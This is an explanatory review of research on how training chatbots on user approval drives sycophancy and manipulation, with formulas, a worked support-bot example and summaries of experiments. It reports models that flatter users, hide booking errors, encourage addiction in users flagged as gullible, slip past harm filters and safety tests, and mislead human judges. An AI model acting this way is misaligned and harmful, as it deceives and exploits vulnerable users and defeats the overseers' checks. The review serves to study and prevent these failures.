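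After these live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, a drop of 10%. The drops were 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote to the other person. In those messages, 75% of people who had read the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one.

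The agreeable version nevertheless did better on every measure of approval. In the live experiment, people rated its answers 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They also reported more trust in its competence and integrity. They did not seem to realise that it was flattering them. According to the preprint, they used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for it as for the critical version. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that the answer came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the answer influenced them just as much.

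The comparison had no neutral chatbot, a weakness Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the preference for the agreeable version may be a dislike of being criticised for eight turns. A neutral version would have been hard to build, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. It's also unclear who was right in the live conversations. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and the critical version disapproved regardless of the details, so some people may have had good reason not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, since outside readers had agreed on who was at fault. In those disputes, too, a company choosing between the two answers by perceived quality, trust or intention to return would have chosen the one that left people less willing to make amends. But nobody observed whether participants came back, so the experiments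 are stronger evidence about ratings than about retention.

### How people rated conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to believe something false, makes a moral judgement that isn't really her own, or acts against her values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming that a user's neighbours are spying on him, or writing every message that a user sends to her boyfriend. Claude models graded the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of their grades were within one level of a human's.

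Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of some kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use and had a rate under 1%.

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, across subject areas. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against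 their values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted.

These two results suggest that ratings pick up only harm that users have noticed. The second result is partly circular, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases, and people who say they regret taking advice are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The first is more informative. Most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it showed no regret, even when they had lost money or damaged a relationship.

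High ratings for conversations that had only the potential for harm can be read more favourably. Someone who asks for a ready-made break-up message and likes the result may have got what she needed. Sharma and colleagues accept that relying on someone else's judgement is often reasonable, as with a doctor, and that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also could not observe how the same people would have rated a different answer. Their data therefore show only that the harmful part of these conversations doesn't put people off enough to lower the ratings, not that people prefer it.

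Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers rather than user approval alone, on 360 artificial requests designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each request and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This hardly changed the proportion of disempowering answers. Unlike the users' ratings, the reward model did not favour such answers, but it didn't reduce them either.

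The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Or better models may make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people leave ratings to complain, and personal conversations become a larger share of those rated. In that case, the meaning of an average rating would change as the product improved, even if personal conversations stayed the same.

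### Goodbyes and daily minutes

Time spent in an app is an even less direct measure of benefit than a rating, since people can stay without liking what they read. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied one moment when this happens, as users say goodbye to companion apps, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. In three sets of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time, and more often after exchanging more messages.

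The researchers examined six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 such farewells, the chatbot replied with one of six manipulative tactics. Sometimes it tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and sometimes it hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie it had just taken.

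In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and out of anger at the attempt to hold them back, rather than enjoyment. In a final experiment, these farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, and needy or coercive language had the worst effect.

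A product team that counted messages per session would see these farewells as a success, while one that tracked retention over several months might see users leaving. This supports OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. However, De Freitas and colleagues measured people's intention to quit, not whether they quit, and their participants had no long relationship with the chatbot. A lonely user who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel wanted when it asks her to stay. The audit also does not establish where the tactics come from. Developers may have written them into the apps' instructions, training on engagement may have favoured them, or the models may have learned them from fiction.

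Whether heavier use does lasting harm is harder to establish. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and used it more compulsively.

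The researchers did not assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT, so heavier use could be a cause of loneliness or a result of it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them later. If someone's partner moved out in the second week, she might become lonelier, see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, and the data would look the same as if ChatGPT had made her lonely. The adjustment for dependence is even weaker, because the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use. A trial would have to randomly assign people different limits on daily use to separate these explanations. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but without a comparison group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not rule out the season or the holidays as the reason.

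The differences between the assigned conditions also make it harder to link minutes directly to harm. People assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text. Yet among people with similar daily use, those with the expressive voice reported less loneliness and less dependence than those with text, though this advantage shrank with longer use. This comparison is not purely experimental, because it controls for time spent, which the voice itself influenced. Participants across the trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, so the results may not apply to people who choose to spend hours with a chatbot.

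Two other trials looked for benefits from sustained use, and Sharma and colleagues, who cite both, say that neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one, over 20 daily sessions. People can evidently trust a chatbot enough to follow its advice without ending up measurably better off. These trials concerned personal conversations, however, and someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may benefit in ways that a well-being questionnaire would miss.

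### When approval and benefit part

Ratings are most reliable when people can check an answer quickly and care whether it is right. If a script crashes, its user knows within seconds, and probably knows better than a paid rater who never ran it. When checking is harder, ratings can reward made-up answers. Suppose a chatbot has no good answer to a fraction e of requests. If it admits this and users give those replies a thumbs-down, its approval rate is 1 − e. If it instead makes up plausible answers and users discover a fraction d of the errors, its approval rate is 1 − ed. With e at 10% and d at 30%, the honest version gets 90% and the bluffing version 97%. Bluffing gets the higher rating whenever users miss any of the errors, although the gap narrows if some users appreciate the honesty.

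Return visits can reverse this result because people can react more strongly to being misled than to being disappointed. If a discovered error drives away c times as many users as an honest "I don't know", the bluffing version loses more users when cd is greater than 1. With d at 30%, a discovered error would have to drive away more than 3.3 times as many. That is plausible for a serious mistake, and is the best reason to prefer retention to ratings.

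The advantage disappears when failures are hidden, because d stays low however long the company waits. A contract summary may omit an important clause, and anyone who could easily have spotted the omission would not have needed the summary. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification, so they do have some protection. But a good justification can accompany a false claim, and the Claude users who went on believing what they had been told gave above-average ratings and had no reason to leave.

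Delayed harm is easier to detect in principle, because users eventually find out about it. A thumbs-up comes too early to reflect the harm, but a later decision to stay or leave can reflect it if the harm arrives while the company is still measuring and the user traces it back to the answer. Tax advice that leads to a fine may meet both conditions. Someone whose friendship cools over a year because she never apologised may not connect this with a chatbot telling her she had done nothing wrong. As Sharma and colleagues point out, users who come to regret following advice may also never return to the conversation to say so.

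A wish for validation causes a different problem, because users may notice the agreement and like it. The argument that users know their own needs is strongest here. Someone who has had a terrible day may want sympathy, and a chatbot that offers it serves her well. Her approval becomes misleading when she wants an honest opinion and gets sympathy presented as one. The participants who called the agreeable chatbot "objective" seem to have been in that position. OpenAI partly concedes the point in its statement, which says that an update earlier in 2025 (the GPT-4o update it withdrew) had made the model too agreeable, and that the company was working to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI also says that when someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think the decision through instead of giving her an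 answer, even though she asked for one.

Dependence makes return visits in particular a less reliable measure of usefulness. Some of the Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues consulted it before almost every action, asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. Each of their visits counts as much toward retention as a visit from someone with a new problem. Combining return visits with other signals does not necessarily help, since a person who is attached to a chatbot may also praise it. Meta's finding that Love reactions to its assistant correlate with retention could therefore reflect attachment as easily as usefulness. A chatbot that taught its users to write difficult emails themselves might also lose some of their visits because it had helped them.

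## How training on successful interactions changes a model, step by step

A user signal that slightly overrates one kind of answer does little damage while a company only reads it in reports. Once engineers train on it, each version of the model gives more of the overrated answers than the last, and the next round of training starts from that version. The simplest such procedure is to fine-tune the model to imitate only the exchanges that count as successful.

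### The update and its two consequences

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the current model gives answer y to request x. Let s(x,y) be the success rate of that answer, the share of exchanges containing it that count as successful, whether success means a thumbs-up, a closed ticket or some other signal. If 1,000 customers send request x, about 1,000 × p(y|x) of them receive answer y, and 1,000 × p(y|x) × s(x,y) of those exchanges survive the filter. The survivors for all answers together number 1,000 × mean(s), where mean(s) is the average success rate of the model's answers to x. A model that imitates the survivors perfectly therefore gives answer y with probability

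new p(y|x) = p(y|x) × s(x,y) / mean(s).

Training a model on its successful interactions makes an answer more common if it succeeds more often than the model's average answer to the same request, and rarer if it succeeds less often. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this procedure success conditioning and gives a positive human rating as one example of a success criterion. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) attributes a method that uses the same update to 1997 work by Dayan and Hinton.

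The update depends only on the ratios between success rates. If one customer in twenty leaves a rating, success rates of 60% and 72% become 3% and 3.6%, but their ratio is unchanged, so the update stays the same. Sparse ratings therefore don't slow the process, as long as the product has enough users and people are equally likely to rate either kind of answer.

The average success rate after the update is the average of s² under the old model, divided by mean(s). Since the average of s² equals mean(s)² plus the variance of s,

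new mean(s) = mean(s) + Var(s) / mean(s).

Now let v(x,y) be the true benefit of the answer, for instance the share of customers whose problem it solves. The same step gives

new mean(v) = mean(v) + Cov(s,v) / mean(s).

The covariance, Cov(s,v), is positive if answers that succeed more often also tend to help more, and negative if they tend to help less. Measured success never falls, because a variance is never negative. True benefit falls whenever the covariance is negative, but a company that tracks only s still sees an improvement.

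This covariance is measured across different answers to the same request, so a correlation across the whole log can be misleading. For example, nearly any answer about changing an address may succeed and help the user, while most answers about lost parcels do neither. Success and benefit would then be correlated across the log, even if the most successful answers about lost parcels were the least helpful.

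An imperfect proxy can also do better than the real thing. Russo compares training on a proxy with training on the true outcome, and finds that the ratio of the two gains in true benefit is

correlation(s,v) × [sd(s)/mean(s)] / [sd(v)/mean(v)],

where sd is the standard deviation. A proxy that separates good answers from bad ones more sharply than the true outcome does can make up for a correlation below 1. In Russo's illustration, 99 options have an average payoff of 0.5, with results that swing between very good and very bad, and one option reliably pays about 0.9. Counting only fairly high payoffs as successes picks out the reliable option faster than an unbiased measure would. If the threshold is too high, however, the volatile options pass it more often, and average payoffs fall. So a proxy can speed up real improvement as long as the correlation stays positive.

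### Thirty rounds with the support chatbot

Suppose the shop's chatbot has two ways of answering customers whose parcels are missing. The honest answer admits that the parcel may be lost and explains how to make a claim. It counts as successful 60% of the time and solves the problem 60% of the time. The other answer is confident reassurance that the parcel is on its way. It counts as successful 72% of the time, because many customers thank the bot and leave, but it helps only 35% of them. At the start, 5% of answers are reassurance. (The figures are invented.)

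The average success rate is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 72% = 60.6%. After one round of training, reassuring answers make up 5% × 72 / 60.6, or 5.9%, of the total. Each round multiplies the ratio of reassuring to honest answers by 72/60 = 1.2, so after k rounds the ratio is (5/95) × 1.2^k.

| Rounds of training | Share of reassurance | Measured success | Customers really helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60.6% | 58.8% |
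| 10 | 25% | 62.9% | 53.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 68.0% | 43.3% |
| 30 | 93% | 71.1% | 36.9% |

Real help falls by about two points for each point that measured success rises. The early changes would be almost impossible to notice. The first round raises measured success by 0.1 points and lowers real help by 0.2, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.7 points in an A/B test with 10,000 customers in each group. Even when the change is fastest, around round 16, real help falls by only about 1.1 points per round. A team could compare each version with the one before it and find nothing alarming, even as the bot lost more than a third of its usefulness over 30 rounds.

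The same procedure would have worked well if the shop had counted an exchange as successful only when the parcel or a refund arrived. The ratio of reassuring to honest answers would have shrunk to 35/60 of its previous value each round, and after five rounds reassuring answers would have made up less than half a percent of the total.

Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the update always leads to the highest success rate available among the answers the starting model gives. In this example, that is 72%, the success rate of pure reassurance. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the process can only amplify behaviour the model already has. Even a rare answer can become common, though. If reassurance had started at one answer in 200 instead of one in 20, it would have taken about 29 rounds to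 reach half of all answers instead of about 16.

So far the customers' reactions have stayed the same. Suppose instead that after round 10 the sceptical customers, who saw through the reassurance, stop using the bot. Among those who remain, reassurance counts as successful 80% of the time and honest answers still 60%. Measured success rises from 62.9% to 64.9% before anyone retrains the model. The ratio of reassuring to honest answers then grows by a third each round instead of a fifth, and by round 20 reassurance makes up 85% of answers instead of 67%. If the two kinds of answer help the remaining customers as often as before, measured success is then 77.1% and real help 38.7%. The users who leave therefore bias the log, as the benefit claimants did, and also change what training selects for.

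If the sceptics instead stayed and complained, and other customers learned to distrust the bot's promises, the success rate of reassurance might fall below 60%. The same formula would then make reassurance rarer every round.

The formulas assume unlimited data and a model that imitates its examples perfectly and treats each request separately. A real model generalises, so a habit of reassurance learned from complaints about lost parcels could spread to complaints about faulty kettles, where customers react differently. Finite logs also miss some rare answers. The example therefore shows the direction of change and how it accumulates, but doesn't predict how many rounds it takes. Experiments give some support for the general pattern. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that training on simulated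 ratings produced harmful behaviour, and that a variant which imitates successes gave similar results in preliminary tests.

### The same effect in reinforcement learning and curated data

Most developers of large chatbots also use reinforcement learning, but this does not escape the problem. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, is a special case of success conditioning in which engineers collect fresh answers after each small adjustment. More elaborate methods usually add a penalty for moving away from a starting model. They maximise

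average reward − w × (distance from the starting model),

where w is the weight of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/w), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how this affects any given behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(r/w) across the starting model's answers. With weak training, sycophancy therefore increases if answers that agree with the mistake have a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

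The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. For each factual question, the user pushed a wrong answer, and the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more replies, the selected answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence that the kind of reply with the higher average reward predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. The reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most questions, so feedback does not push towards flattery on every question.

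The percentages may be different for a product's own users, because the replies came from models told to either agree with the user or correct them, and the scores came from reward models built mostly for general use. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the percentages would be worse. A user with a mistaken belief both writes the request and rates the answer, and may prefer an answer that shares the belief. An independent rater is less likely to hold that belief.

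Selection can happen even if nobody at the company trains on ratings. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can enlarge the one she likes best. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train later models on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this arrangement. It extends the formula that reward models use for two answers to a choice among K pictures, so that a user's chance of picking each one is proportional to e^r, where r measures how much she likes it. When K is large, a model trained only on the chosen pictures is updated as before, with e^r in place of the success rate. The average of e^r rises each round by an amount at least proportional to the variance of e^r. That variance shrinks towards zero, and the model ends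 up producing only the best-liked kinds of picture that it could produce at the start.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, simulated users selected 2,500, and the researchers retrained the model on those. When the simulated users preferred aeroplanes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. In another test, the users preferred images that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever the category. The mix of categories still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Similarly, a shop that rewards clear, confident answers could get fewer answers to questions that have no clear answer, even if nobody prefers one subject over another.

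### When retraining settles down

The departure of the sceptics changed the data only once, but a product's users may respond to each new version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a framework for this. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Let D(θ) be the data that results from using a model with settings θ. Repeated retraining chooses each new model to have the smallest error on the data produced by the previous one. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error of all models when each is judged on the data it would itself produce.

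Perdomo and colleagues use a coin flip to show that the point where retraining settles can differ from the optimum. Let X be +1 or −1. The model predicts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX, but its prediction influences the coin, so the actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), whereas the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

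With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads when X is +1, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. It is overconfident, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions make the coin more predictable. An optimal model in a product that predicts what people want could similarly push them towards habits that are easy to predict. Neither stability nor optimality guarantees that the result is good for them.

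Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure is smooth and has a sufficiently pronounced minimum, and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together, but this can be a weak assurance of performance. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the only stable model, yet that model has the largest error of any when each is judged on the data that results from deploying it.

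The theorems cover models that make predictions, so they don't apply directly to a chatbot trained on successful conversations. But the shop's bot also has stable points. Once every answer is reassurance, every exchange kept for training contains reassurance and training changes nothing, although the bot helps only 35% of customers. Training also leaves a bot unchanged if it always gives honest answers, but as soon as a few reassuring answers appear, their share grows. An engineer who sees only that the model has stopped changing can't tell which of the two bots she has.

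### Selection for changing the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's input data that its own behaviour causes. For example, a news site that shows inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and make the remaining ones more interested in such articles. Some shifts are welcome, as when a collision warning leads a driver to brake. But a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable readers.

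Many training methods adjust a system only according to immediate results, so they give it no credit for changing its users. Krueger and colleagues say that the incentive to change users is then present but hidden. They tested how easily it could start to affect behavior with a simple repeated game. A program that "cooperated" lost half a point immediately and gained a whole point in the next round. Since the training counted only immediate points, the programs should never have learned to cooperate, and under ordinary training they almost never did.

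The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Programs that happened to cooperate scored better later, so more copies of them survived, even though each program's own training still didn't factor in future scores.

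A simulated news recommender gave similar results. Adding population-based training made its predictions more accurate, and also made readers' interests change faster and further. The readership changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps it typically consisted of a single type of reader. Krueger and colleagues had built the readers to be changeable in these ways, so the simulation doesn't show how easily real people change. It does suggest that choosing between versions of a product can reward effects on users that the training of each version doesn't reward. A company that trains only on immediate ratings, but keeps whichever version has the best retention after three months, may be selecting for such effects.

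The researchers tried to prevent this by continually moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that each program's influence on the future would benefit another program. Moving the programs worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

### What slows or stops the drift

Training has nothing to amplify when a model always gives the same kind of answer. With two kinds of answer in shares p and 1 − p, both the variance and the covariance contain the factor p(1 − p), which is zero when either share is zero. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident enough to correct a mistake whatever the user believes has little sycophancy to select from. Variation also has no effect if the answers succeed equally often, and little effect if their success rates are close. In an example of Russo's, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round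 of training raises the average success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Real improvement also needs variation, so removing it all would stop the model from getting better.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far training can change the model, but usually not the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction can change if a few rare answers have extremely high rewards. Ferbach and colleagues find that t rounds of training on curated outputs, with many options to choose from each time, have the same effect as a single round of reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 1/t, so the implied penalty gets weaker with each round. The penalty keeps its strength if engineers always measure the distance from the original model, but if they measure it from last month's version, each round can move the model the same distance again, and the drift accumulates.

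Fresh outside data pulls the model back more directly. Suppose each of the shop's training sets combines exchanges that survived the filter with answers from the original mix, 5% of which are reassurance. If the original answers make up a tenth of the set, the share of reassurance settles at 46%. It settles at 15% if they make up a fifth, and at 6% if they make up half. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiments with the confidence-based preference, mixing in real photographs kept the ten categories roughly balanced, while the average reward still rose before levelling off. Their guarantee that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data holds only if the curated share is below 1/K, which for four pictures means less than a quarter.

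How much outside data is needed depends on how strongly users favour the wrong answers. Once the sceptics have left the shop, a training mix with one-fifth original data holds reassurance at 31% instead of 15%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator when some of the people choosing its images were trying to mislead it. The content of the data matters too. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into their training, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly.

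The other option is to change what counts as success. Shapira and colleagues derive how large the penalty for agreeing with a false belief must be, at minimum, to keep training from increasing sycophancy, but engineers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and training might reinforce sycophantic answers that the detector misses. The shop could add a second check and keep only the exchanges that pass both. Reassurance succeeds 1.2 times as often as honesty, so to reverse the drift, the second check would have to pass reassuring answers less than five-sixths as often as honest ones. After the sceptics leave, that limit falls to three-quarters, so a check that was strict enough at first could stop working even if it didn't change.

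## Experiments in which training on feedback produced manipulation

The selection formula predicts that training will favour whatever users reward, but not whether a safety-trained language model would ever produce manipulative answers for them to reward. Williams and colleagues gave the first controlled demonstration with user ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each round had four steps:

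1. The model talked to simulated users. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.
2. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers marked the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.
4. They adjusted the model's weights to make replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second group less likely. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), works with yes-or-no verdicts on single answers.

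They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

### Therapy, bookings, advice and politics

In the therapy setting, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal, and gave higher ratings to replies that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely.

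In the booking setting, the model's reservation software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when it mentioned the error, and the model learned three ways to avoid mentioning it. It claimed that the booking had succeeded, asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

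The third setting involved people who were undecided about an action such as smoking for the first time. A language model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the advice. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model left out the risks, and many more users went ahead. In the fourth setting, users asked political questions that revealed their views. The model often agreed with them even before training, and afterwards it agreed with the most extreme of them.

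The original model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from this political agreement and some of its advice on actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Some of what the model learned also carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only on advice about actions consistently made false claims about bookings.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their design are unrealistic. In reality, booking software doesn't always fail, and harmful actions don't usually turn out well. They reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. That is fair, though it applies better to some settings than others. If every risky action pleases the user, encouraging risky actions will obviously earn higher ratings. The more surprising result is that the model's safety training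 did so little to prevent it from learning to encourage them.

### Singling out 2% of users

Some people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging the addiction, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Notes attached to each conversation, like those in a chatbot's memory, described users in the first group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and users in the second as independent. Only the first group gave high ratings to harmful encouragement.

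Even when this group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model receives the notes as part of its input, so it can learn to answer the two groups differently, which earns higher ratings than treating everyone alike. The other 98% never see the harmful answers, so they cannot rate them down. Training only on extreme ratings may also have contributed. If the exploitable 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the conversations marked thumbs-up.

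The researchers gave a model trained with 10% exploitable users two versions of a message from a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work, each with different notes about him. The model told him to take a small hit to get through the week when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but warned him about relapsing when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

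The researchers had also told this model to write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though in this case it also mentioned keeping him coming back. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

Notes calling someone gullible may make the targeting too easy, so the researchers tried several alternatives, this time with half of the users exploitable. In one, the notes said only that the user's favourite colour was red, for exploitable users, or blue, for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible, perhaps because that word had made it more careful. In another, there were no notes and the opening messages revealed little about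 the user. The model struggled to tell the groups apart in conversations with one reply, but did so easily in those with two. When the opening messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others. The model therefore does not need explicit notes to target users, but these tests do not show that it could find a 2% minority without clear clues.

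### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on ratings. The first was to add examples from public safety datasets to every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, probably because general safety examples seldom resemble a conversation with an exploitable user. The ratings from those users therefore still determined what the model learned to say to them.

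The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tested four versions of this filter:

- a simple question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful;
- the same question with a written set of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed;
- the simple question again, but with the rejected conversations used as examples of what to avoid.

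The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking. The filter missed much of this subtler steering, even though it had access to the error messages and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deception.

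The therapy and political filters failed differently. They removed most of the clearly harmful conversations but left borderline ones that GPT-4o-mini considered acceptable. Training on those was enough to make the model consistently produce answers that the filter would have rejected. A model can extend the pattern in filtered examples beyond what the filter would allow.

Standard safety tests often missed the change as well. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy. In one, the model answers quiz questions for which the user suggests an answer. In the other, it gives feedback on work that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. They also tested whether the model completes sentences in toxic ways. Scores often barely moved, even after training in which all users were exploitable. When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original.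 Adding safety data improved models' scores on the tests but did not remove the harmful behaviour.

None of these tests includes the cue that triggers the behaviour, a person who appears to depend on the chatbot. A developer can look for the behaviour in conversations like those used in training, where GPT-4o-mini was good at spotting blatant cases. Outside testers usually don't have those conversations.

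### Human judges

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is that language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also argue that the result matters if even a small minority of people would give exploitable feedback, either because they like agreement or can't see everything the software does. Some people may give misleading feedback on purpose, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback was enough to spread false information to other users.

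Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tested models with about 7 billion weights on tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements, and they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

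For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model using a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments. They trained another using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human ratings to build a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

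| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

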